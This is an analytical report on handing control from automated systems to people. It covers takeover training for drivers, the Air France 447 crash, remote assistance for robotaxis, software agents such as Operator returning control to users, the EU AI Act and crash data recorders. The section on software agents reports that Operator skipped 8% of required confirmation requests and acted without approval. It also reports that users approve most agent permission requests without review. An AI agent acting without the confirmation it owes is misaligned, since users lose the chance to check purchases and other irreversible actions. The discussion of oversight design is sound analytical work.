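### Check, assess, take over

*Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles* (Shaw, Large and Burnett, 2020) describes a handover routine developed at the University of Nottingham called CHAT, for "check, assess, take over". The driver first checks herself, the road for hazards, all the mirrors and her blind spot. She then assesses her position, the road, the situation and her next step. She takes the controls only after that.

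The team tested the routine on 24 experienced drivers in a simulator. Eleven spent 15 minutes on a narrated presentation about conditional automation and CHAT, and 13 spent the same time reading a user manual. All 24 practised a takeover before the test drive. After about ten minutes of automated driving, they got 60 seconds' notice, followed by a ten-second countdown.

| Measure | CHAT group | Manual group |
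|---|---|---|
| Average mirror checks, from the start of automated driving to the end of the handover | 47 | 16.8 |
| Drivers who noticed a car following too closely | 10 of 11 | 3 of 13 |
| Average time to first glance at the road | 7.3 seconds | 21.3 seconds |
| Average time to abandon the other activity completely | 9.1 seconds | 32.5 seconds |
| Average time spent preparing to change lanes afterwards | 4.3 seconds | 2.3 seconds |

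The CHAT group did not control the car measurably better, and they felt more time pressure. People who had read the manual came to trust the automation more, but those who had learned CHAT did not. Some of the difference in mirror checks is unsurprising, because the training told people to check their mirrors. Noticing the tailgating car is better evidence, because that was the purpose of the checks.

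These results are hard to apply to Regulation 157 because the drivers had 60 seconds' notice. A driver who first looked at the road after 7.3 seconds would have less than three of the regulation's ten seconds left. The CHAT drivers would presumably have hurried if given less time, but the experiment does not show how much of the routine they would have completed.

### What practice adds

A more recent trial used shorter warnings. In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided 48 new drivers, with an average age of 22, into three equal groups. One group received only basic instructions. Another also learned about the system's limits, distraction, past crashes and the driver's legal responsibilities. The third learned all of this, then practised the steps of a takeover, with four repetitions and feedback on each. In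 the simulator, all three groups did mental tasks on a screen until they were warned to take over, 6 or 10 seconds before reaching roadworks or thick fog.

Both groups with extra training took over about 0.8 seconds sooner than the group with basic instructions. At the road's speed limit of 120 km/h, a car travels about 27 metres in that time. Practice did not make drivers take over sooner than the lessons alone did, but it seemed to make them steadier. Drivers who had practised stayed an average of 11 centimetres closer to the centre of the lane than the basic group, and they found takeovers less demanding. Trust did not differ between the groups.

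The faster reactions may have come from the lessons on responsibility. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by DeGuzman and Donmez, in which drivers trained on their responsibilities took over sooner than drivers trained on the system's limitations. A course that covers only the limitations may therefore leave out the most useful part, the driver's responsibilities.

However, before the request, the drivers who had practised also spent less of their time looking at the task screen, with a share about 23 percentage points lower than in the basic group. Part of the benefit may have come from watching the road instead of from taking over more skilfully. The CHAT drivers, too, checked their mirrors while the car was driving. Keeping watch in this way is good for safety, but it partly turns conditional automation back into assisted driving. An owner who bought the system to read while the car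 drives may not keep up the habit for long.

Neither team tested its drivers again weeks or months later, so these trials do not show how long the gains last.

### Why skill fades

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave people to handle the rest, but the automation deprives those people of practice. A skilled operator makes small, well-timed corrections, while one who is out of practice tends to overcorrect. Yet these out-of-practice operators mostly have to step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

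Engineers have the same worry about cars. Sergio Savaresi, a professor of automatic control at the Politecnico di Milano, said in Seymour's *L3 ALKS* (2022) that specialists were generally concerned that people would gradually lose the ability to drive. Someone who rarely drove would be like a newly licensed driver, yet would have to take control at a critical moment.

That is a forecast, and direct measurements of skill loss in car drivers appear to be scarce. Most owners of a system that drives on motorways will still drive themselves to the motorway, so they will probably keep basic control of the wheel and pedals. They are more likely to lose skills they practise only on motorways, such as judging the speed of a car approaching from behind at 130 km/h. New drivers are at greater risk because they may never develop that judgement.

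Regular takeovers give drivers practice but can also teach them bad habits. In the week-long commuting experiment, drivers were very unsteady immediately after taking over, though their steering improved over the week. But Shaw and colleagues report that drivers also put less effort into rebuilding their awareness of the road as the days passed, and stayed with their own activities for longer. Their trust kept rising, even after an emergency handover on the fourth day with only ten seconds' notice. Someone who has taken over many times without trouble may therefore steer smoothly but barely check the road.

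Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, failing that, giving them simulator practice. A car could offer a practice takeover every month or so on a quiet stretch of road and tell the driver afterwards about any mirror she failed to check. It should clearly label the exercise as practice, because otherwise she may start to treat real takeover requests as drills.

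### Who could insist on training

A licensing authority has the most power, since it can refuse a licence. Bazilinskyy and colleagues propose that examiners check whether a candidate looks all round after a takeover request, searches for the reason for it, takes over unprompted when the system is obstructing traffic, and confirms which mode the car is in. But a Dutch driving test lasts only about 30 minutes, too short to show whether someone stays alert during a long, dull journey. Most people also take the test once, when they are young, and may not buy a car with conditional automation until decades later.

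Car dealers meet buyers at the right time to teach them to take over, but only briefly. According to a 2015 J.D. Power report cited by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, American dealers spent about 30 minutes handing over a new car. Dealers also have little reason to test whether customers can take over and fail those who have just paid.

An insurer could offer a discount to drivers who complete a course. It could also make training a condition of cover for the driver's own injuries. Requiring training for all cover would be a mistake, because a stranger hit by an untrained driver would then have nobody to compensate them.

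The most direct way to enforce training is for the car to lock automated driving until the driver has shown that she can take over. Existing locks require much less, such as watching a video in the case of Drive Pilot customers in California. From 2021 to 2022, Tesla decided which owners could try its Full Self-Driving beta, an assisted driving system, by scoring their ordinary driving on measures such as hard braking and close following. That score could identify careful drivers but did not test them on takeovers.

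A more useful lock would require, say, three good takeovers in light traffic, with the driver watching the road throughout, before the car let her look away. Bazilinskyy and colleagues recommend a similar order, in which drivers show that they can supervise the system before they are allowed to stop. The researchers borrow the idea from aviation, where pilots master manual flight first. Carmakers will object that customers dislike tests, and a company that introduced one alone might lose sales to its rivals, which is a good reason for regulators to impose the same lock on every manufacturer.

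Governments have mostly preferred advice, and none of the following measures requires private motorists to show that they can take over. In 2025, China's Ministry of Public Security issued guidelines that, according to Wang and colleagues, oblige carmakers to run robust training programmes for both assisted driving and conditional automation. American authorities recommend consumer education. In 2021, Britain's Department for Transport suggested in-car lessons, demonstrations at the point of sale and online courses. The European Union's 2025 driving licence directive gives driver assistance more weight in the tests for new drivers.

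### Borrowed and rented cars

Even a borrower who has learned to use another make may not recognise the controls or the terms. Zhang, Guo and colleagues compared manuals from 12 carmakers and found that the same assistance features had different names and worked at different vehicle speeds.

People may accept a lesson in an unfamiliar car if it is easy to take. For *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025), Greatbatch, Young and colleagues asked people to drive a Ford with assisted driving along a 107-mile (172 km) route. They offered some drivers a video to watch while parked and others short interactive lessons at set points along the road, but did not tell anyone to use the training. More than 80% of those offered the interactive lessons completed most or all of them. Between 66% and 74% of participants said they would use each type of training in a rental car.

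These figures are encouraging, but they would probably be lower in ordinary life. The participants knew they were in a study and may have paid more attention than someone who collects a rental car at midnight and wants to get to her hotel. The team also chose a route with light traffic and did not measure whether the lessons improved anyone's driving.

The safest approach is to apply the takeover lock to every driver the car doesn't recognise. This is only a small inconvenience to the borrower, who can still drive the car himself. A personal key is not enough to identify the driver, since the owner will usually lend the key along with the car. A camera would work better but raises privacy concerns. Regular renters could carry proof of training on their phones, as long as the proof applied only to systems with the same signals and controls.

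### Drivers with disabilities

Standard training may not suit disabled drivers. CHAT requires drivers to check the blind spot, and a driver with a stiff neck may need an extra mirror or a camera to do this. A deaf driver needs captions on a narrated lesson and should practise with the vibrating seat instead of the chime. Someone who brakes with a hand lever and steers with a knob on the wheel cannot put both hands on the rim, so an instructor should not teach her that grip.

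A driver who needs an adapted car should practise taking over in her own car, and the manufacturer should check that the system recognises how she does it. European licences already record the adaptations a driver needs, so an examiner could test takeovers with the same equipment. A test used to unlock the system should measure whether she becomes aware of the traffic and controls the car in time. A test that counted head turns could exclude a capable driver who can't turn her head.

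### Can training make short notice safe?

Sceptics say that no amount of training can make it safe for consumers to take over at short notice. That depends on how short the notice is. Nobody could have trained Uber's operator to respond to an alarm that sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Savaresi told Seymour that in some emergencies even a professional driver would not manage.

With only a few seconds' notice, training could help some drivers, but not enough. The illustrative distribution of takeover times used earlier has a median of 3 seconds. If training made every driver 0.8 seconds faster, as in the trial with new drivers, the share who had done nothing by the end of three seconds' notice would fall from 50% to about 35%. Giving untrained drivers two more seconds' notice would reduce it to about 20%. These figures count only the first movement of the wheel or pedal. The CHAT drivers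 spent 4.3 seconds just preparing to change lanes, so a driver with three seconds' notice would have to skip most of what she had learned.

Drilling people to brake at once without thinking would not help, because the car can brake sooner than any driver when braking is the right response, and when it is the wrong one, the driver needs time to find that out. The sceptics of training are therefore right about takeovers with two or three seconds' notice.

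Their claim is too strong when drivers have ten seconds to take over, because a driver who has learned to look before steering then has time to do so. On the same assumptions, training would reduce the share of drivers who had not responded after ten seconds only from 2.2% to 1.6%, so it would mainly help the others use their time better. Manufacturers should still set the transition period for untrained drivers. A company that shortened it because its customers had taken a course would be relying on gains that researchers have measured only on the day of the lesson.

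## Handovers to pilots, remote operators and users of software agents

Airline pilots train for takeovers throughout their careers, yet some still respond badly when an autopilot disconnects. Remote operators of driverless vehicles and users of software agents usually have more time to respond, because the system can stop and wait for them. But they often know little about what it was doing, which makes taking over harder.

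| Setting | Time available | Training | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Control passes at once; the crew may have under a minute to steady the aircraft | Licence, training on the aircraft type, regular checks | The captain throughout, though courts can also hold the airline and manufacturer liable |
| Driverless vehicle with remote help | Seconds to minutes, usually with the vehicle stopped or moving slowly | From the operating company | Mainly the operating company or the vehicle's keeper |
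| Software agent | Usually as long as the user likes | Usually none | Largely the user, under the provider's terms |

### When an autopilot disconnects

A pilot can switch off an autopilot, but it also disconnects by itself when, for example, its sensors disagree. An alarm sounds and the pilot has control immediately, with no transition period. The autopilot can't perform a minimal risk manoeuvre like a car's, because an aeroplane cannot pull over. At cruising height, the crew has several minutes before the aircraft could hit anything, but they can lose control of it much sooner.

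The pilot's responsibility does not change at the handover. In the United States, eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes that pilot, normally the captain, directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. The British rule, CAA's *SERA.2010 Responsibilities*, applies "whether manipulating the controls or not" and lets the captain depart from the rules of the air when safety makes this absolutely necessary. The captain therefore has power to match the responsibility, whereas a motorist cannot change the conditions for switching control or the length of the transition period.

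The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the American aviation regulator, applies the same principle to the whole crew. Every pilot must know where the aircraft is going and be able to fly it by hand, and the "pilot flying" controls the aircraft whether the autopilot is on or off. In law, then, an autopilot is closer to assisted driving than to conditional automation, and a captain has no equivalent of the British user-in-charge's immunity.

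### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from the plane's recorders in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The captain had gone to rest about ten minutes before the emergency, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed.

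| Time after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust. One co-pilot takes control and soon pulls the nose up |
| 5 seconds | A stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
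| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. This crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and then fell at around 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up.

The handover signal worked, in that both co-pilots noticed the disconnection and one took control at once. But the alarm did not indicate the cause, and although the aircraft's computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, the crew received no message about it. The screen listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, which BEA thought made a simple fault look complicated.

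The unreliable airspeeds had also caused the flight controls to switch to a mode that lacked the usual stall protection and responded differently in roll. The pilot flying therefore had to control an aircraft that handled unfamiliarly, at night and in turbulence. The investigators attributed his first abrupt movements partly to shock. They could not establish why he kept raising the nose, and could only infer what he was thinking from his words and actions.

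Two other features of the design may have misled him. Guidance bars on his display disappeared and came back, at times indicating that he should raise the nose. The stall warning also stopped whenever the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the readings of the wings' angle. When he correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. On at least two occasions he reacted by wrongly pulling the nose back up, which silenced the warning.

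The captain's return shows why extra time may not help. He came back with nearly three minutes left, but he had missed the whole sequence of events, and the co-pilots could only tell him that they had lost control and tried everything. The investigators doubted that anyone could have recovered the aircraft by then without an exceptionally clear understanding of what was wrong.

### Trained, but for a different emergency

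All three pilots had formal training. In the 15 months before the accident, the captain had completed three training sessions, two base checks, a check on an ordinary flight and two ground courses. All three had recently used a simulator to practise flying with unreliable airspeed readings.

That exercise followed a scenario the crews knew, and it produced none of the screen messages that appeared on the night of the crash. The co-pilots had no high-altitude practice in the procedure or in flying by hand. BEA also found that other crews with similar faults had not used the emergency procedure and had often dismissed the stall warning as false. Those flights ended safely, so Airbus, Air France and the authorities had concentrated on replacing the probes and had not noticed that the procedure was failing. Air France replaced the probes on the first of its aircraft two days before the crash.

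It would therefore be wrong to blame the accident on two unusually poor pilots. The investigators recommended regular training in recognising and recovering from stalls, including at high altitude. They also criticised the captain's handover to the co-pilots. He had left without clearly saying who was in charge, and the co-pilot he implicitly chose had less than half the other's flying hours.

### Who was to blame

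BEA investigates to improve safety and does not assign blame, so the question of blame went to the French courts. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but it still went to trial, and a court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026).

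Airbus announced in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that it was appealing the conviction to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, and pointed out that the ruling contradicted the earlier decisions. Newsday (2026) reported that Air France also said it would appeal.

If the ruling stands, it will be a rare exception to the moral crumple zone, since the court blamed the companies rather than the pilots. It also shows that a captain's final authority does not protect a manufacturer or an airline from prosecution. But the pilots had died and could not be tried, so the case reveals little about how the court would have treated a surviving crew.

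### Keeping pilots in practice

American airlines must now train pilots to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings and to recover from stalls. In non-binding guidance, the FAA also encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and sometimes an entire flight, when weather, traffic and workload allow. It recommends unexpected exercises, because a pilot who expects an exercise may only show that she has memorised the routine. It warns airlines against arbitrary quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month.

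European guidance is more cautious. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, asks airlines to practise manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. It wants them to assess carefully when that is appropriate, and to use flight data to check whether the benefits outweigh the loss of precision. The disagreement is reasonable, because practice on real flights exposes passengers to some risk now to reduce a rarer risk later, and nobody has measured either risk precisely enough to settle the right amount of practice.

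Pilots want to practise flying by hand. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations*, an advisory from the aviation safety group for the Americas, drew on 5,650 survey responses and concluded that pilots can lose manual skills if they don't use them regularly. But according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), some pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear that monitoring software will flag their mistakes. The article's survey covered only about two dozen airlines, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. A separate analysis at one airline outside Europe found that 25 to 30% of pilots used a significant amount of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, a sign of poor technique.

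Car manufacturers could face the same problem. A driver who thinks her insurer will see every clumsy practice takeover may decide not to practise.

### Advising a driverless car

A vehicle with nobody at the wheel may still need help from a remote operator. In remote assistance, the operator gives information or permission and the vehicle continues to drive itself. In remote driving, the operator steers, accelerates and brakes over a data connection.

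When a Waymo robotaxi cannot interpret a scene, such as a lane partly blocked by cones, it sends camera images and a question to a remote human assistant. The assistant might confirm that the lane is closed or suggest a path. The car then plans its own movement and can reject a suggestion it calculates to be unsafe. It does not need an answer within ten seconds if it can wait without endangering anyone.

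Delay matters far more in remote driving. If images take a quarter of a second to reach the driver and commands take as long to reach the vehicle, a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in addition to the distance it covers while the driver reacts. If the connection fails, the remote driver can do nothing. The vehicle must therefore be able to stop by itself, just as a car with conditional automation must if its driver is asleep.

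A remote assistant who answers a question does not have to react within a fraction of a second but can still be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent an assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no and the car drove past, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. The car was still driving itself but had relied on the assistant's answer.

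Workload limits how quickly a person can respond. In 2023 Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, said that its cars needed remote help 2 to 4% of the time and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. If each of 20 cars needs help 3% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once about 12% of the time. If ten assistants shared 200 such cars, requests would outnumber assistants only about 4% of the time.

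In practice, however, requests are not independent, because one event can affect many cars. When a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars requested confirmation at junctions at once. The backlog delayed answers, and some cars stood still and blocked traffic. A company that staffs its control room for an average day will have too few people during such a surge.

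### Remote operators in British and German law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for journeys with no user-in-charge. On these journeys, a licensed operator will have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems, and passengers will not have to take over. The Act does not count a vehicle as travelling autonomously while a person controls it, or monitors it in order to intervene immediately. A company therefore could not call a van self-driving if somebody in an office had to watch the road and be ready to brake. Most of this scheme still awaits regulations due in 2027.

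Since 2021, German rules for driverless vehicles have required a technical supervisor, a person who can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes and can switch the vehicle off. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously, but must respond when the vehicle signals a problem. The vehicle's keeper remains strictly liable to injured people and must also insure the supervisor's liability. The supervisor is not legally the driver, so an injured person would have to prove negligence to recover damages from the supervisor personally.

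A separate German regulation has allowed trials of remote driving since December 2025 and treats the person steering from a distance as a driver. This division is sensible because a remote driver can reasonably be held responsible for the steering, while someone who has only answered a question about a photograph should be responsible only for that answer.

Responsibility will be hard to assign when the company's own arrangements cause a mistake. If a remote assistant approves an unsafe manoeuvre after twelve requests in five minutes, the company should bear most of the responsibility because it chose the staffing.

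### When a software agent returns control

Suppose a traveller asks a software agent to book a flight to Lisbon. The agent opens a browser, compares fares and fills in the forms. It may then return control for several reasons:

- the airline's website requires a password or a test that the visitor is human;
- the next page asks for card details;
- the next click would buy a ticket that the traveller cannot cancel;
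- the instructions were unclear, for instance about whether she would accept a stop in Madrid.

OpenAI built most of these conditions into Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025 and later merged into ChatGPT. The user took control of the browser to enter passwords and payment details. The agent asked for confirmation before placing an order or sending an email, and on some sensitive websites it paused if the user stopped watching. It refused some tasks, including bank transfers. Anthropic's browser agent also asks for permission before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data.

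A software agent's handover signal is usually a message in the chat window with a button to approve or take control, sometimes with a notification on the user's phone. Unlike a driver, the user doesn't have to respond immediately. But her time is sometimes limited, because a fare may rise or a booking page may expire while the agent waits.

Agents do not always stop when they should. In OpenAI's own tests of Operator on 607 tasks, the agent requested confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. In the other 8% there was no handover, so even a careful user would have had nothing to review. These figures are from early 2025 and later agents may do better, but the missed requests are what providers most need to measure.

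### Approval without review

People often stop checking what they approve. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. A study it published the month before found that new users let the agent act without individual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

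These figures are not proof of carelessness, since most requests may have deserved approval. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. That can work well for a programmer who can read the code and undo a mistake, but less well for the traveller, who may not notice that the agent has chosen the wrong month until after it has paid.

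More confirmation requests could make matters worse. If the agent asks before opening every page, the traveller will learn to press "approve" without reading, and she will probably do the same when asked to approve the ticket. A better design would let the agent take harmless, reversible steps without asking and show one clear summary before the purchase: "Lisbon, 14 March, one stop, €214, no refund." It should also point out anything the agent assumed, such as the stop in Madrid.

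### Who answers for the booking

Providers' terms put most of the responsibility on the user. In its 2025 consumer terms for people outside Europe, OpenAI told users to check output before relying on it and limited its liability to $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic told consumers in its terms not to rely on an agent's actions without confirming that they were accurate.

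Such a warning is reasonable when the agent stops and shows the user what it is about to do. It makes little sense when the agent completes an action without asking, because the user cannot check the action in advance. Courts, particularly in Europe, may also refuse to enforce parts of these terms against consumers.

The traveller may owe the airline the fare for a flight she did not want, because electronic-transactions laws in most American states recognise contracts made through software even if no person reviewed the individual transaction. The EU's 14-day right to cancel online purchases does not normally cover flights. She might claim from the agent's provider, but its terms could limit her compensation to less than the ticket price.

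### The EU AI Act

Three articles of the EU's AI Act come close to a general law on handovers, but only for "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions covering the system's capabilities, limitations and foreseeable risks, and the measures for human oversight. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

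Together, these provisions cover the explanation and training that Japan's guidelines only recommend. They do not set a warning time or assign liability for each stage of a handover.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. An agent that rejects job applicants counts as high-risk, but a holiday-booking agent normally does not. The Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so the traveller would have none in any case.

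These articles largely do not apply to cars and aircraft. Article 2 leaves them to their own approval laws, although the EU must take the requirements in Articles 13 and 14 into account when it writes certain new technical rules under those laws. It does not have to consider Article 26. A carmaker's duties on takeover requests therefore still come from the UN regulations, and the AI Act gives private drivers no right to training.

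### When the user has minutes

The most useful lesson from cars is that a handover signal should include the reason for the handover. "Take over" was enough to make the Air France co-pilots act, but they needed to know that the airspeed readings had failed. A remote assistant needs to know what the car cannot identify, and a traveller needs to know which choice the agent could not make. The signal should also include what the machine has already done, since a person with ten minutes can use that information, even though a driver with ten seconds mostly can't.

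Responsibility should likewise be clear in advance, and the provider should remain responsible for the state of the task it hands over. A traveller who approves an accurate summary can fairly bear the consequences. But if the agent has hidden a charge or entered the wrong passenger's name on an earlier page, the mistake resembles the bad situation a driver inherits when she takes the wheel.

The ten-second minimum does not apply when a car is stationary or a booking is paused, because noticing an error then matters more than responding quickly. Providers should therefore test users by planting mistakes and counting how many they catch. Monitoring a user's eyes would add little, because someone can look at a summary without reading it.

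An agent should also handle silence differently from a car. When a driver fails to respond, the car must act, because it is moving and doing nothing could kill somebody. An agent that gets no response should normally wait, for example by not buying a ticket. If waiting could cause harm, as when the agent has cancelled the old flight but not yet booked the new one, the provider should have designed it to book the new flight first.

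## Recording the handover and deciding responsibility after a crash

A driver who has crashed on a motorway may honestly misremember the few confused seconds around the crash, including whether the car was still steering. Unlike a traveller who disputes a booking, she cannot reread an agent's messages, so police, insurers and courts rely on the car's records. A British driver who claims immunity will also need those records, because the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* puts the burden of proof on her.

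### What the car has to record

UNECE Regulation 157 requires every car with an approved system to have a recorder for automated driving. Many cars also have an event data recorder, which typically stores speed, braking and similar figures for the few seconds before an impact. The recorder for automated driving keeps a list of events instead.

| What an investigator wants to know | Entries that help |
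|---|---|
| Was the system driving? | Activation and deactivation |
| Did it request a takeover, and why? | The request, with one of eight reasons, such as a planned event, a fault or an unavailable driver |
| How did the driver take over? | Deactivation by the system's own control, or by steering, braking or accelerating |
| Did the car overrule the driver? | Reduction or suppression of the driver's input |
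| What did the car do by itself? | Emergency manoeuvres, minimal risk manoeuvres and, in some circumstances, lane changes |
| Did something break? | Severe failure of the system or the vehicle |
| When was the crash? | A detected collision, or the signal that triggers the event data recorder |

Each entry includes the date and the time in whole seconds, accurate to within one second. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version in use at that moment, since a later update may have changed the switching conditions. If several events have the same timestamp, the recorder must preserve their order.

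Logging times only to the second is imprecise when the transition period lasts ten seconds. Suppose the log puts the request at 14:05:10 and the takeover at 14:05:20. The driver realistically took about 9 to 11 seconds, since one clock usually makes the same error in both entries, though the range would be 8 to 12 if both times were wrong by a full second in opposite directions. Even the narrower range is too wide to tell whether she acted before her immunity ended. A car that controls its brakes in milliseconds could easily log events to a tenth of a second.

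*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, compares the recorder to an aircraft's black box, but the recorder captures less about what the person in control was doing. French investigators could reconstruct the last minutes of Air France 447 down to the pilots' words, whereas the list in Regulation 157 has no entry for a driver who looks up, checks a mirror or puts down a phone. A driver who spent nine seconds looking around would leave the same record as one who spent them asleep. A recorded request to take over also doesn't prove that the chime was audible. And none of the four listed reasons for deactivation quite fits a car that hands over control as soon as it has confirmed that the driver is holding the wheel and watching the road.

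Regulation 185 should fill some of these gaps. UN recommendations summarised by GlobalAutoRegs add records of the fallback user's response and any departure from the operational design domain, along with continuous data on the vehicle's movement and sensors around a collision. A correction proposed in April 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would make camera images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. If a car crashed 12 seconds after a takeover request, the images would miss the request by five seconds. A 20-second window would cover a whole ten-second transition period and the start of the stop that follows.

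### Who keeps the record and who can read it

The data must survive the impacts used in UN crash tests, and investigators must be able to read them through the car's standard diagnostic socket even if the car's main power supply has failed. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. UNECE notes that its experts were considering a minimum of 2,500 entries, or about six months of use at 14 entries a day.

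UNECE leaves access to the recorded data to national law. A country may even require the date and clock time to be left out of the data that investigators retrieve alongside the event data recorder's, so that events are timed only in seconds before the crash. Investigators could still reconstruct the handover but would find it harder to compare the log with a phone record or another driver's dashcam footage.

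Germany sets its own rules in section 63a of the Road Traffic Act. As the text in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909) stood after an amendment in May 2026, the car must store its satellite position and the time whenever:

- control passes between the driver and the system;
- the system asks the driver to take over;
- the system develops a technical fault.

Authorities that deal with traffic offences may obtain the data they need for a case. After an accident, the car's keeper must arrange for the data to go to anyone who needs them to bring or defend a claim, which could include a driver who had borrowed the car. This duty does little to help those people if only the manufacturer can extract the data, and the Act leaves the question of where the data are stored to later regulations.

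German law requires the data to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. Three years is slightly too short, because the ordinary limitation period is also three years but starts at the end of the year in which the injured person learned of the claim. Someone hurt in March 2027 could normally sue until the end of 2030, nine months after the data must be deleted. Britain's two law commissions avoided this problem in 2022 by recommending that data be kept for 39 months, three months longer than the usual time limit for injury claims there. Britain has not yet issued its detailed rules.

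In *Comparative Analysis of Liability Frameworks for Automated Vehicles*, Roussou, Kontaxi and colleagues found that the United States has no uniform recording rule for settling liability. Under a 2015 federal law, the data in an event data recorder belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and other people generally need consent or a court order to access it. The researchers also found no unified rule in China, but a mandatory national standard for recorders in automated cars began to apply there in January 2026. Legal Daily reports that in October 2026 the Beijing Financial Court, the local financial regulator and the country's insurance association published a legal analysis of insurance disputes over connected cars, including the rules on producing data as evidence.

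Manufacturers often hold a fuller record than the car does. In the *Benavides* case, Tesla told the injured people's lawyers that it could not find important crash data. Their expert then recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent Tesla a copy within minutes of the crash, as The Washington Post reported in August 2025. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything, but few claimants could afford an expert to recover such data.

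Roussou and colleagues propose a fast way to obtain a minimum file of evidence, covering takeover requests, minimal risk manoeuvres, the health of the sensors and whether the car was within its operational design domain. Fast access would help both sides, since an innocent manufacturer also benefits from a quick answer. The objection is privacy, because a record of each handover can also reveal where somebody was and when. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party has said that liability is not the main purpose of the recorder. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let people see activation and deactivation data on the car's display, but data protection rules could restrict access to the times. Without the times, a record showing that a driver had taken over would be of little use to her.

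### Switching off just before impact

An accurate log can still be misleading. Suppose a system fails to recognise a parked fire engine until the last moment and switches itself off 0.8 seconds before the collision. The log correctly shows that the system was off at impact, which suggests that the person was driving. But at 108 km/h, she had only 24 metres in which to notice the problem, understand it and brake.

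In June 2022 NHTSA reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than one second before the first impact. A system may switch off this late because it can no longer cope or because the driver brakes at the last moment, so the figures do not establish some critics' conclusion that Tesla designed Autopilot to escape blame. The analysis also counted against the drivers, who were supposed to be watching the road. Where video was available, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact.

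NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Tesla's own statistics include crashes in which Autopilot switched off up to five seconds before impact. A 30-second window is useful for finding crashes worth investigating but too broad for assigning blame, because it includes crashes in which the driver took over in good time and then made an ordinary mistake.

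Some rules still depend on whether the system was on at the moment of the crash. California requires automated cars to keep at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision that happens in autonomous mode. Read literally, this excludes a car whose system switched off one second before the collision. Regulation 157 is better here because its recorder logs events whether or not a crash follows. But all four reasons it lists for deactivation are driver actions, so if the system switched itself off, investigators would have to look for an explanation among the entries for failures.

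The log can also mislead in the driver's favour. If she sleeps through a takeover request and another vehicle hits her car as it stops, the log shows that the system was driving at impact.

### The Xiaomi crash, second by second

The crash of a Xiaomi SU7 in Anhui province on 29 March 2025 shows how much can depend on one or two seconds. Three days later, Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data. The car was using assisted driving, so the driver had no transition period.

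| Time (p.m.) | What Xiaomi reported |
|---|---|
| 10:27:17 | Assisted driving is switched on; the speed is 116 km/h |
| 10:28:17 | The car gives a mild distraction alert |
| 10:36:48 | It warns the driver to hold the wheel |
| 10:44:24 | It warns of an obstacle and begins to slow |
| 10:44:25 | The driver takes over, turns the wheel 22 degrees to the left and presses the brake pedal 31% of the way |
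| 10:44:26 | The wheel is 1 degree to the right and the brake pedal is at 38% |
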